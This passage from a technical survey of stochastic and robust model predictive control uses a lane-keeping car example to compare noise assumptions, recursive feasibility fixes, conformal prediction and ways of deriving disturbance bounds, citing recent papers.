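Suppose the car's nominal path stays at the centre of the lane and the feedback halves the error *e* at every step, so that *e*⁺ = 0.5*e* + *w*. The pushes *w* are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m. Halving the error divides its variance by four, and each push adds 0.01 m². The variance *s*² therefore settles where *s*² = 0.25*s*² + 0.01, which gives a standard deviation *s* of 0.115 m.

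The left edge of the permitted range is 1 m away, or 8.66 standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian, the probability that the error exceeds 1 m is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ per step. No position is safe indefinitely under Gaussian noise, but at ten steps per second the car would cross that edge about once in a billion years, so this position is safe for practical purposes.

If the engineer knows only the mean and variance, the best available guarantee is Cantelli's inequality:

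> Pr(*e* ≥ *t*) ≤ *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

For *t* = 1 this is 1.3%, or once every eight seconds. No tighter bound follows from the mean and variance of the error alone, because an error that is 1 m one time in 76 and −1.3 cm otherwise has the same mean and variance and reaches the edge exactly that often.

That distribution is contrived, but a plausible one also causes a large error. Suppose the wind is calm 99.36% of the time and otherwise pushes the car 1.25 m to the left or right with equal probability. The standard deviation of the pushes is again 0.1 m, but the wind carries the car over the left edge about once in 310 steps. The Gaussian calculation underestimates this probability by a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

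Sub-Gaussian noise is an intermediate assumption. A variable *X* with mean zero is sub-Gaussian if there is a number *σ*², called its variance proxy, such that E[exp(*sX*)] ≤ exp(*σ*²*s*²/2) for every *s*. All bounded noise with mean zero is sub-Gaussian. A sub-Gaussian variable has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with Pr(*X* ≥ *τ*) ≤ exp(−*τ*²/2*σ*²) for every positive *τ*. Ao and colleagues show that a linear system propagates the variance proxy in the same way as a variance. If the pushes have a proxy of 0.1², the bound for the car is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

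The choice of assumption determines how far the nominal path must keep from the edge:

| Allowed chance of crossing the edge, per step | Margin if Gaussian | Margin if sub-Gaussian | Margin from mean and variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 m | 0.28 m | 0.50 m |
| 1% | 0.27 m | 0.35 m | 1.15 m |
| 0.05% | 0.38 m | 0.45 m | 5.16 m |

A 5% limit over 100 steps requires the values in the last row. With a Gaussian or sub-Gaussian assumption, the planner still has more than half of its room, but with only the mean and variance, it would need a lane more than 10 m wide.

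To measure what happens when the assumption is wrong, Ao and colleagues computed sets that should contain the error 95% of the time, then simulated noise from several distributions. At the worst time step, the Gaussian sets contained the error 89% of the time for the mass on a spring, 94% for the screw and only 64% for the rocket, whose noise grew sevenfold near the ground. The sub-Gaussian sets contained it about 99% of the time in all three tasks. In a closed-loop test on the mass, the sub-Gaussian controller broke the limit in 5% of 100 runs at the worst step, the maximum allowed, and the Gaussian controller broke it in 10%. A controller that used only the variance never broke the limit, but its average cost was 65% higher than the sub-Gaussian controller's.

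Ao and colleagues estimated the variance proxies from 5,000 samples. A gust that occurs once in 10,000 steps has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample that size, and the estimate would then not reflect it.

A chance constraint also does not limit how far the car goes over the edge. With the gusty wind above, a margin of just 0.16 m satisfies a 1% limit because large errors are rare. The planner may drive 0.84 m from the centre, where a gust would throw the car more than a metre out of its lane. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probability with a measure of risk such as conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. For this wind that average is about 0.7 m, so the path would have to stay within 0.3 m of the centre. A gust would still carry the car out, but only half as far.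 Schießl and colleagues prove that a plan exists at every step and that the risk limit holds in operation. Computing the risk exactly is difficult outside special cases such as Gaussian noise, so they suggest approximating it by sampling or using an upper bound.

### Why the next plan may not exist

Suppose the planner starts each plan from the measured position and allows a 5% chance of crossing the edge at the next step. If the pushes are Gaussian, it must aim for 0.84 m or less. Full steering moves the car 0.5 m, so an acceptable plan exists only from positions up to 1.34 m. A car that aims for 0.84 m ends up beyond 1.34 m whenever a push exceeds five standard deviations. That happens about three times in ten million steps, or once in four days of driving at 0.84 m. The car is then already out of its lane, and the planner has no acceptable plan.

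Robust invariance excluded this case in the tube proof, but nothing excludes it when the noise is unbounded. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) concludes that in general no controller can then guarantee both a plan and constraint satisfaction at every instant. It instead limits a discounted sum of violation probabilities, in which later steps count for less, and lets that limit change over time so that a plan always exists.

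Bounding the noise doesn't guarantee a next plan either. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) explains that a plan that respects its constraints only with a stated probability doesn't account for some disturbances within the bound, and one of these can lead to a state with no acceptable plan. Adding constraints that hold for every disturbance within the bound fixes this. The car may still break its limits occasionally, but the guarantee of a next plan again depends on the worst case.

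### Planning from the predicted state

*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) gives a method for keeping a plan available under unbounded noise. The planner starts each new nominal path at the point the previous plan predicted, not at the measured state. Because the predicted point contains no noise, the shifted plan from the perfect-model proof is always acceptable.

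The feedback still uses the measurement, and the planner chooses the path with the lowest expected cost from the measured state. As in tube MPC, the error doesn't depend on the plan, so the engineer can set the margins in advance, here from the error's distribution.

If an acceptable plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. At each step the constraints hold with the stated probability, provided that the linear model is correct and the noise has the assumed mean and variance. The noise may be correlated over time. A large enough disturbance can push the steering computed by the feedback past any limit, so the steering limit also becomes a chance constraint. Guaranteeing that the steering never exceeds its limit generally requires bounded noise.

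The stated probability is calculated at the start of the drive. Suppose the nominal path runs at 0.6 m and a push of 0.9 m carries the car to 1.5 m. If the planner leaves the path there, the feedback brings the car back to about 1.05 m, and the chance that it is still outside the lane at the next step is 69%. The planner has an acceptable plan throughout, and the 5% limit still holds, because it allows a few drives to leave the lane, including those with such a push. An engineer deciding whether this particular car should carry on needs the 69% figure.

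Hewing and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of a simple system whose speed had to stay within a limit with 80% probability. At the worst time step, 8% of the runs broke the limit. This rose to 19.8% when they cut the actuator's strength to a fifth of what the model assumed. With the weakened actuator, a controller that planned from the measured state whenever possible kept violations to 11%, but at a much higher cost. Adding a penalty for predicted violations to the original method reduced them to 11.3% at a more moderate cost.

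For nonlinear systems, where the error depends on the plan, *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) derives margins that hold whatever controls the planner chooses. The method keeps hard limits on the controls, but its basic version relies on a system whose dynamics shrink errors without feedback. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Knaup and Tsiotras, 2024) handles linear systems that change over time by using covariance steering, which plans the spread of the state as well as its mean.

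### Recovery modes and softened constraints

To benefit from helpful disturbances, many controllers plan from the measured state whenever it allows an acceptable plan, and from the predicted state otherwise. They still have a plan at every step, but the chance constraint may no longer hold.

*Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) explains the flaw in the usual proof. A whole run may violate the chance constraint even though each plan satisfied it when the planner made it. If the controller last used a measurement five steps ago, every measurement since then has been unusable. The disturbances are therefore more likely to have been bad, and the original probability no longer applies. In one of the paper's examples, a controller with a one-sided margin broke its limit more often than allowed.

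They prove that switching is safe for linear systems under these conditions:

- The pushes are independent and identically distributed.
- Their distribution has a single central peak, in a suitable sense.
- The margins come from symmetric sets.
- The margins do not shrink back to their initial size when the planner restarts from a measurement.

Under the same conditions, the planner may start from any point between the predicted and the measured state. In the main example, this reduced the average cost to 82.0% of plain feedback's, compared with 82.3% for switching and 83.0% for using the predicted state alone. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023) blends the two variances as well as the two states.

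Teutsch and Leibold (2026), in *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances*, also switch between the two starting points. Their guarantee is a probability given the most recent measurement that allowed a plan. This is more informative than a probability given only the start of the drive, but it leaves out what later measurements, which allowed no plan, reveal about the car's position.

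The third repair is to soften the constraints, so that the planner can violate them but incurs a penalty for doing so. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) lets the planner choose an imaginary starting state from which an acceptable plan exists, and penalizes the distance between that state and the real one. The optimization problem then always has a solution. The system settles near its target, at a distance that depends on the disturbances, and the total constraint violation has a bound that grows with them. However, the method no longer guarantees, even probabilistically, that the constraint holds at any particular step.

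When controls are limited and noise is unbounded, this method also needs a system that returns to its target by itself. The lane car does not return by itself, because without steering it stays wherever the last push left it.

### Sampled scenarios

An engineer without a formula for the noise can use the scenario approach, which means recording or simulating many disturbance sequences and requiring the plan to work for all of them, or all but a few. In the simplest case, the planner needs one margin for one step and uses the largest of *N* independent sampled errors. If the noise is continuous, the chance that new errors exceed this margin with a probability above *ε* is (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. Limiting the probability of exceeding the margin to 5% with 99.9% confidence takes 135 samples, and limiting it to 0.05% takes about 13,800.

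Kerz, Teutsch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Tube-Based Stochastic Predictive Control*, set their margins this way and can discard a chosen number of samples. They also assume a known bound on the disturbances, because without one they could guarantee that a next plan exists only with some probability.

The calculation assumes that the samples come from the distribution the controller will encounter. In the rocket task, sets that Ao and colleagues built from 100,000 sampled trajectories contained the error only 64% of the time instead of 95%, because the test used different controls from the calibration, a mismatch that more samples would not have fixed. Köhler and Zeilinger saw a related effect in a simulated chain of masses with friction, where the squared prediction error was 50 times larger under strong forcing than with no control. They add that recursive feasibility requires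 margins for arbitrarily distant steps, which sampling can't supply for a nonlinear system.

### Guarding against nearby distributions

Distributionally robust control makes the set 𝒫 explicit and requires the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in it. The set may contain all distributions with a given mean and variance, which gives the Cantelli margins in the table. It may instead contain all distributions within a chosen distance (the radius) of an estimated one.

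A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Moving 1% of the probability by one metre gives a distance of 1 cm, as does moving all of it by 1 cm. Suppose the engineer estimates that the lane car's error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.115 m, and allows for any distribution within 1 cm of that estimate. The worst of these is the Gaussian with its largest 1.4% of errors moved to the edge. The guaranteed limit on the chance of reaching the edge therefore rises from 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.4%, slightly worse than the limit from Cantelli's inequality.

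If the radius is too large, the controller has no acceptable plan. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes the same problem for a probabilistic tube, where an overly conservative radius tightens the constraints and may leave no permitted states. Köhler and Zeilinger guard against every distribution of independent, zero-mean noise whose covariance stays within a known bound. In their closed-loop test, the controller broke its limits at most 0.17% of the time, although it was allowed 5%. It was still an improvement over controllers that planned for the worst possible noise, which found no acceptable plan in that test.

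Someone has to supply the radius, or the covariance bound or variance proxy used in its place. Teutsch and Leibold learn the system from recorded inputs and outputs, so they don't need an exact model. But their proof assumes a known set that contains the system's true parameters, a feedback that stabilizes every system with parameters in that set, and a known variance proxy for the noise.

Statistics can justify a radius that covers the error of estimating a distribution from a limited number of independent samples, and this radius shrinks as samples accumulate. It does not cover a change in the wind, so an engineer who measured the gusts in summer must decide on other grounds how different they could be in winter.

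## Where the error bound comes from

The tube around the lane car extends 0.2 m on either side because the engineer assumed that no push exceeds 0.1 m. Most of the literature on robust control starts from an assumption of this kind, as Waszak and Andrisani (1999) noted in *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation*. Researchers had paid less attention to how anyone would obtain an accurate model and bound in the first place. There are four main ways to do it:

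| Source of the bound | What goes in | What comes out | What the engineer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical argument and tests | Laws of motion, measured extremes | A range for each uncertain quantity | The tests covered the worst conditions that will occur |
| Set-membership identification | Recorded motion, a bound on the disturbance | Every parameter value consistent with the recording | The disturbance bound and the form of the model are right |
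| Kernel bounds | Measurements, a limit on how sharply an unknown function varies | A band around the estimate at every state | The limit is right |
| Conformal prediction | Past prediction errors | A margin that the next error exceeds with at most a stated probability | The next error could be shuffled in among the past ones |

### Physical argument and tests

Friction limits how hard a car can brake. Physics gives an upper bound of *μg* on deceleration on a level road, where *μ* is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, measured in tyre tests, and *g* is 9.8 m/s². A coefficient between 0.5 and 0.8 gives a bound between 4.9 and 7.8 m/s², close to the range in the opening example.

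Writing out the formula also shows that it omits factors such as road slope. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², so the lower end of the range falls from 5 to 4.5 m/s² and the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 40 to 44 m. An engineer who knows that no road on the route is steeper than 5% can include this effect in the bound.

People who know tyres and roads can check every number in such an argument. But tests on dry and wet asphalt do not bound the friction on ice, and some effects will not appear in any formula. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, found that no theory existed for choosing the bounds systematically. They wrote that in practice an engineer runs many experiments to try to separate the effects of noise from those of model error.

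### Keeping every parameter that fits the data

Set-membership identification starts with a range of parameter values and discards those inconsistent with the measurements. The lane car with uncertain steering follows *x*⁺ = *x* + *θu* + *w*, where the steering strength *θ* lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the push *w* satisfies |*w*| ≤ 0.1. If the controller steers by 0.4 and the car moves 0.49, then 0.4*θ* lies between 0.39 and 0.59, because the push contributed between −0.1 and 0.1. This puts *θ* between 0.975 and 1.475, and the original range lowers the upper limit to 1.2. Later measurements may narrow the range from 0.975 to 1.2 further, but they cannot widen it.

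With several parameters, the set of possible values is a many-sided solid, and each measurement cuts pieces off it. Parsi and colleagues keep the directions of its faces fixed and solve a small linear program for each face to find how far inwards it can move. The number of faces therefore never grows, but the set keeps some values that the data have already excluded.

How much a measurement narrows the range of possible *θ* depends on the control. In the lane, one measurement confines *θ* to an interval of width 0.2/|*u*|, which is 0.4 at full steering and 2 at a steering of 0.1, while driving straight gives no information about *θ*. The controller of Parsi and colleagues therefore predicts which values the next measurement would exclude and includes that benefit when it chooses a control, so it may steer harder than the task requires. Its constraints still use the larger set that past measurements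 have established, so a wrong prediction reduces performance but does not compromise safety.

In *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets*, Zhang, Gheorghe and colleagues (2026) compute the set of all linear models that could have produced one recorded trajectory, without needing a starting range. They then build a feedback rule and terminal sets that work for every model in that set. The trajectory must contain enough independent variation in the states and controls.

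Both methods take the bound on *w* as known, and a wrong bound can do damage undetected. Suppose the true steering strength is 0.85 and the push in the first measurement was 0.15, outside the bound. The car moves 0.34 + 0.15 = 0.49, as before, and the controller rules out the true value. At the next step it steers by 0.5, there is no push, and the car moves 0.425. The remaining range is now 0.975 to 1.05. This narrow range excludes the true value, so the controller will plan with a tube that is too thin.

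The controller can detect the mistake only if the measurements contradict each other. At full steering, a push of more than 3.75 cm against the direction of steering would leave no value of *θ* consistent with the data. This would show that one of the controller's assumptions was false, but not which one.

### Data can refute a bound but not confirm it

An empty parameter set is a simple case of what control engineers call model validation. Smith and Doyle posed the general question of whether a model with bounded noise and bounded modelling errors could have produced the recorded inputs and outputs. Their method looks for the smallest noise and modelling error that reproduce the recording. If these exceed the bounds, the recording refutes the model. They concluded that it is "never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it", since a later experiment may still refute a model that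 is consistent with the recording.

Suppose the largest push in 1,000 steps of driving is 0.08 m. That rules out every bound below 0.08 m, but bounds of 0.08 m, 0.1 m and 10 m are all equally compatible with the data. More driving can rule out more small bounds, but it can never rule out large ones. Smith and Dullerud (2002), in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, therefore describe the result of such a test as a lower bound on the mismatch between model and system. If the model can reproduce a recording, they say only that the recording "corroborates" the model.

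The test can still be demanding. Smith and Doyle worked with the frequencies in a signal, while Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) worked directly with the recorded sequence in *A time-domain approach to model validation*. One result from that paper, which Smith and Dullerud restate, covers modelling errors that may vary over time but amplify their input by at most a factor *γ*. Such an error can explain a recording only if, at every moment, the sum of squares of the unexplained motion so far is at most *γ*² times that of the commands so far.

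Suppose *γ* is 0.2, the steering commands are 0.1 and then 0.4, and the unexplained movements are 0.03 and then 0.02. The movement over both steps is well within the limit, but the movement in the first step is not, because a command of 0.1 allows at most 0.02. The second command cannot have caused the first movement, so the recording refutes the model.

A recording also doesn't show what kind of error occurred. If the controller steers by 0.4 and the car moves 0.48, a push may have added 0.08, or the steering may be 20% stronger than modelled. Smith and Doyle point out that the whole mismatch can be attributed to either cause. The choice matters because a steering error can destabilize the lane car, which a bounded push can never do. With feedback −0.5*e*, if the steering were more than four times as strong as modelled, each correction would leave a larger error on the opposite side, and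 the car would soon leave its lane.

### Bounds from smoothness

Set-membership identification needs a formula with a few unknown parameters. When nobody knows the formula, engineers often use Gaussian-process regression, which estimates an unknown function *f* from measurements. At each point *x* it gives an estimate *μ*(*x*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*x*), which is small near the measurements and grows away from them. Under suitable assumptions, the following band contains the whole function with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

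> |*f*(*x*) − *μ*(*x*)| ≤ *βσ*(*x*) for every *x*, where *β* = *B* + (*R*/√*λ*) √(ln det(*I* + *K*/*λ*) + 2 ln(1/*δ*))

The long term accounts for measurement noise. *R*² is a variance proxy for the noise, *λ* is the noise variance that the regression assumes, and *K* is a matrix of similarities between the measured points. The engineer chooses the similarity function, called the kernel. *B* is an upper limit on the norm of *f* in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that can be built from the kernel. For many kernels, the norm is high if the function is large or varies rapidly.

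Without noise the band is simpler, and one measurement is enough to show what *B* does. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give it in the form

> |*f*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ *P*(*x*) √(*B*² − ‖*s*‖²)

where *s* is the function of smallest norm that fits the data and *P*(*x*) depends only on the kernel and the measured points. Let *f* be the push on the lane car at each place along the road, and suppose the engineer has measured it once, exactly, as 0.06 m. At a nearby place with a similarity of 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048 m, *P* is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and ‖*s*‖ is 0.06. If *B* is 0.1, the margin is 0.048 m and the push is at most 0.096 m, just within the bound of 0.1 m. If *B* is 0.2, the push could be 0.16 m. The measurement shows only that the norm is at least 0.06.

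Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined this constant in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system by trial and tries only settings that the band marks as safe. They ran it 10,000 times on an artificial function whose norm they knew, with a target of at most 1% unsafe runs where they used the formula:

| How the width of the band was chosen | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
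|---|---|
| *β* fixed at 2, a common shortcut | 2,862 |
| Formula with *B* at a quarter of the true norm | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |

The error bound holds when *B* is right. But Fiedler and colleagues knew of no way to derive *B* from realistic prior knowledge, except in trivial cases. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about typical engineering knowledge. Choosing a very large *B* doesn't solve the problem, because the band may then be too wide for the algorithm to try anything new, and nobody can say which values count as very large.

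Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing *B* with a Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on the function's slope. If a setting *x* gave a measured value *y* and the noise is at most *E*, the value at *x*′ is at least *y* − *E* − *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′. This bound holds with certainty rather than with high probability, and an engineer can judge a slope more easily than an RKHS norm. But someone still has to supply *L*. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues obtained it by evaluating the target function on a fine grid and adding 10% to its steepest slope. This method is impossible when the function is unknown and some settings are dangerous to try.

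Another reply is to estimate the norm from data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate random functions that fit the measurements and choose *B* from the upper end of their norms. They prove that *B* is large enough with a stated probability, assuming the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. The engineer no longer guesses *B* but still chooses how to generate the functions, including the range of their random coefficients. A wider range gives larger norms.

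Wenzel and colleagues use the fact that ‖*s*‖ rises towards the true norm as measurements become denser. For many kernels, the rate of this rise is known from theory if *f* is somewhat smoother than the method otherwise requires, so they fit a curve to the rise and extrapolate. In 16 tests with a known norm, their estimated upper limit was always within 0.6% of the true value, though in one test it was very slightly too low. They acknowledge that extrapolating from finitely many points is partly heuristic.

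The method requires exact measurements on a dense grid, with up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for two. Every point must also be safe to measure. Unlike the wind on a road, the function in the control example meets these conditions. It is a predictive controller for a chemical reactor, so a computer can evaluate it anywhere without running the reactor.

### Conformal prediction

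Conformal prediction uses only the sizes of past prediction errors to set the error bound. It assumes that these errors are exchangeable with the next one, meaning that shuffling them all would not change their joint distribution. It does not need a correct model, a smoothness constant or a limit on the size of the disturbances.

If *n* past errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1. The probability that it is larger than all the others is therefore at most 1/(*n* + 1), and ties can only lower that probability. With 99 past errors, a margin equal to the largest of them fails with probability at most 1%.

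For a general limit *δ*, the rule is to sort the past errors and use the one in position

> ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 errors and a 5% limit, the margin is the 950th. If the position is greater than *n*, there are too few data and the margin is infinite. The method is called split conformal prediction because the engineer splits the data, fits the model to one part and measures its errors on the other. Errors on the fitting data would usually be too small.

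*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the union bound to cover a whole plan of *T* steps, allowing *δ*/*T* at each step. A 5% limit over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 past errors. A limit of one in a million over 100 steps allows one in 100 million per step, which requires about 100 million past errors. Recording that many at ten steps per second would take 116 days of continuous driving.

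Successive steps are rarely exchangeable, because a gust that lasts three seconds produces 30 large errors in a row. The engineer can avoid this by treating each ten-second drive as one sample and recording only its largest error. A 5% limit then requires 19 drives, and a one-in-a-million limit requires 999,999, which is again about 116 days of driving.

These probabilities are averages over both calibration samples and situations. With 1,999 independent errors, the chance of a miss at the next step is 0.05% on average, but there is a 14% chance that the margin from a particular sample has a miss rate above 0.1%. The scenario approach needed about 13,800 samples for the 0.05% limit because it required 99.9% confidence that the margin obtained would meet it. If one step in 2,000 takes place on a wet bend, a margin that fails on every wet bend can still meet the 0.05% limit.

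### When the planner chooses the data

Planning can break exchangeability because the planner's actions determine which errors occur next. Suppose the engineer calibrates the lane car's error margin on data from a human driver who steers hard once in 10,000 steps. The model's error is at most 5 cm in gentle steering and 30 cm in hard steering. A sample of 2,000 steps has an 82% chance of containing no hard steering, and the margin is then at most 5 cm. If the planner steers hard to pass every parked van, the error exceeds that margin every time, even though the margin was right for the human driver. The sampled sets in Ao and colleagues' rocket task failed for the same reason.

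Choosing the plan with the largest predicted clearance makes an error larger than the margin more likely, even if the planner uses only familiar actions. Suppose the planner compares 20 plans with the same real clearance, and the model's errors about them are independent. Each plan has a 5% chance of having its clearance overestimated by more than the margin. Because the real clearances are equal, the planner picks the plan with the most optimistic error. The chance that this error exceeds the margin is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

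Other people may also react to the planner. Suppose the calibration data show how drivers respond when a human merges in front of them with a two-second gap. If the resulting margin lets the planner merge with a one-second gap, drivers will respond differently. The engineer can record new data with the planner in control, but the new margin will change the planner's behaviour and therefore the drivers' responses. Even if the planner never changes, pedestrians who learn that the car always stops for them may step out more often.

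Nath and colleagues plan with a learned world model. To reduce the mismatch between calibration and operation, they calibrate on randomized runs with varied starting states and goals, and they keep planned states inside a region that contains most of the calibration data. The region doesn't limit actions, so the planner can still take a rare action in a familiar state. They state that their guarantee assumes the errors in operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data.

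### Adjusting the margin after each error

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the margin during operation. Cao and Bansal (2026) describe the method in *When World Models Lie*. The controller has a target miss rate *α* and a working rate *α*ₜ, which starts at *α*. At each step it sets the margin so that a share *α*ₜ of past errors would have exceeded it, observes the new error and updates the working rate:

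> *α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *λ*(*α* − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and *λ* is the step size. A miss lowers the working rate and so widens the margin, while each success lets the margin narrow a little. If the working rate falls to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite and no miss can occur until the rate has recovered. For any sequence of errors, even one chosen by an opponent, this guarantees that

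> |misses/*T* − *α*| ≤ (max{*α*, 1 − *α*} + *λ*)/(*Tλ*)

With a 1% target, a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is 1.04/50, or 2.08%. The guarantee therefore allows a miss rate of 3.08%, or about 31 misses, compared with 10 at the target rate. The inequality is looser than necessary because it limits shortfalls and excesses by the same amount. Following the update rule from its starting value shows that at most 11 misses can occur.

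However, even 11 is only a limit on the average, and a single miss invalidates a tube. The method widens the margin only after the miss, when the car may already have hit the van.

The low count also depends on infinite margins. With these settings, the first miss can lower the working rate from 0.01 to −0.0395, and each later step raises it by 0.0005. The margin then stays infinite for 80 steps (eight seconds at ten steps per second), during which the planner can't certify any plan. Cao and Bansal avoid this by capping the margin at a value calibrated on recorded trajectories. With the cap, their limit on the miss rate holds only with a stated probability, and only if the new trajectory is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

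## How a wrong model breaks the guarantee

The tube proof for the lane car assumes that no push exceeds 0.1 m. If a push reaches 0.11 m, the proof no longer applies, but the car may still stay in its lane. How wrong the assumptions can be before a constraint breaks depends on the kind of error, and a wide margin against one kind may give little protection against another.

### Strong winds and a sloping road

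Suppose the car's nominal path stays at the centre of the lane and the controller steers by −0.5*x*. As before, if no push exceeds *d*, the car stays within 2*d* of the centre. It therefore stays within the 1 m limit as long as no push exceeds 0.5 m, which is five times the assumed bound.

Now leave the wind at 0.1 m and change the road. Many roads are higher in the middle so that rain drains off. Suppose this one falls away so steeply that it moves the car outwards by 0.45 m per step for every metre between the car and the centre. (The figure is exaggerated.) The true system is then

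> *x*⁺ = 1.45*x* + *u* + *w*

The controller still steers by −0.5*x*, which gives *x*⁺ = 0.95*x* + *w*. Each step now removes only 5% of the error instead of half, and the error can build up to 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2.0 m, twice the distance to the edge. With a coefficient of 1.5, the feedback cancels the slope but does not reduce the existing error, so pushes can add up without limit. Above 1.5, the error grows even in still air.

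So the controller tolerates five times the assumed wind, but it fails on a sloping road even when the wind is as assumed. The two results are consistent if we count the slope as part of the disturbance. The model predicts *x* + *u*, so the gap between prediction and reality is 0.45*x* + *w*. Inside the lane, this gap can reach 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55 m, just over the 0.5 m the controller can absorb.

| True coefficient of *x* | Share of the error left after each step | Largest possible error | Largest disturbance inside the lane |
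|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (as modelled) | 0.50 | 0.2 m | 0.10 m |
| 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.0 m | 0.50 m |
| 1.45 | 0.95 | 2.0 m | 0.55 m |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | no limit | 0.60 m |

We can count the slope as a disturbance if we argue one step at a time. The slope term 0.45*x* is at most 0.45 m only while the car is in its lane, which is what we want to prove, so assuming that bound for every step would be circular. With a coefficient of 1.4, a car in its lane now meets a disturbance of at most 0.5 m, so it is still in its lane at the next step. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) builds a tube's error bound from model error in a similar way. Its bound covers only states in a stated operating range and controls up to a stated limit, and it grows with that limit.

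The figure of 2.0 m also assumes that the steering has no limit, but the car can steer by at most 0.5 m per step. If the wind pushes outwards at full strength, the car crosses the edge after 14 steps. From there the controller's steering command exceeds this limit, and six steps later the car is more than 2 m from the centre. Beyond 1.11 m the slope moves the car outwards by more than 0.5 m per step, so even full steering in still air can't bring it back.

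The modelled car has no such point of no return, because full steering brings it back from any distance once the pushes fall below 0.5 m. An engineer who trusts the model would therefore be wrong about both whether the car leaves its lane and whether it can recover. One version of Köhler and Zeilinger's penalty method respects the constraints for disturbances up to a chosen size and recovers from larger ones, but it can't help a car that the road itself pushes outwards.

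The steering is strong enough to keep the car within 0.1 m of the centre. A controller that accounted for the slope could do this by steering by −1.45*x*, which would use at most 0.145 m of steering per step.

Errors in a growth factor do more damage over long plans. If a system multiplies existing errors by *L* at each step and adds a new error of up to *c*, the total after *n* steps can reach

> *c*(*L*ⁿ − 1)/(*L* − 1)

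*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies this formula to a drone model with *L* = 1.05 and *c* = 0.151, without a feedback rule to shrink the error. After 29 steps the error can reach 9.41, and leaving room for it uses up 31% of the permitted range of altitudes and 37% of the permitted range of velocities. If the true *L* were 1.10, the error could reach 22.4, more than twice the planner's margin.

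### The largest disturbance a plan can absorb

Knowing whether a certificate exists for pushes of up to 0.1 m is less useful than knowing how much larger the pushes could get before no acceptable plan was left.

In the lane, the nominal path holds at a distance *z* from the centre. The largest push *δ* that satisfies *z* + 2*δ* ≤ 1 and *δ* ≤ 0.5 is 0.5 m at the centre, 0.25 m halfway to the edge, and 0.1 m at *z* = 0.8, where the car passes the parked van. A certificate for 0.1 m exists in all three places, but it has no margin beside the van.

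Cai, Abdelghany and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Primal–Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC*, do the same for linear systems in general. They start from a set of disturbances with a fixed shape and ask how far it can be scaled up before the planner runs out of acceptable plans. They call the answer the reserve, *ρ*(*x*), and compute it with this optimization problem:

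> *ρ*(*x*) = the largest *δ* ≥ 0 for which some plan *z* satisfies *Gz* + *qδ* ≤ *b* + *Hx*

Here *z* lists the planned controls, and each row of the inequality is one limit at one step of the plan. Each entry of *q* is the amount by which that row's limit must tighten when *δ* grows by one unit, and *Hx* accounts for the present state. Everything is linear in *z* and *δ*, so standard software can solve this quickly as a linear program.

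The distance to the nearest limit is a poor substitute for the reserve, because a vehicle moving towards the limit has a smaller reserve than one at the same position moving away from it. Cai and colleagues give the example of a simple vehicle, described by its position and velocity, that can accelerate at up to 1 m/s². In two states equally far from the position limit, the vehicle can absorb a disturbance of 0.032 m/s² in one but only 0.0009 m/s² in the other, a ratio of 35.8.

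The method is mainly used to find how much reserve remains after a push larger than the certified size. Solving the full problem again may take too long, so the computer finds lower and upper limits on the reserve instead. For the lower limit, it takes the shifted plan and adjusts a few of its controls to suit the system's new state. If a plan works, the true reserve is at least as large as the reserve under that plan.

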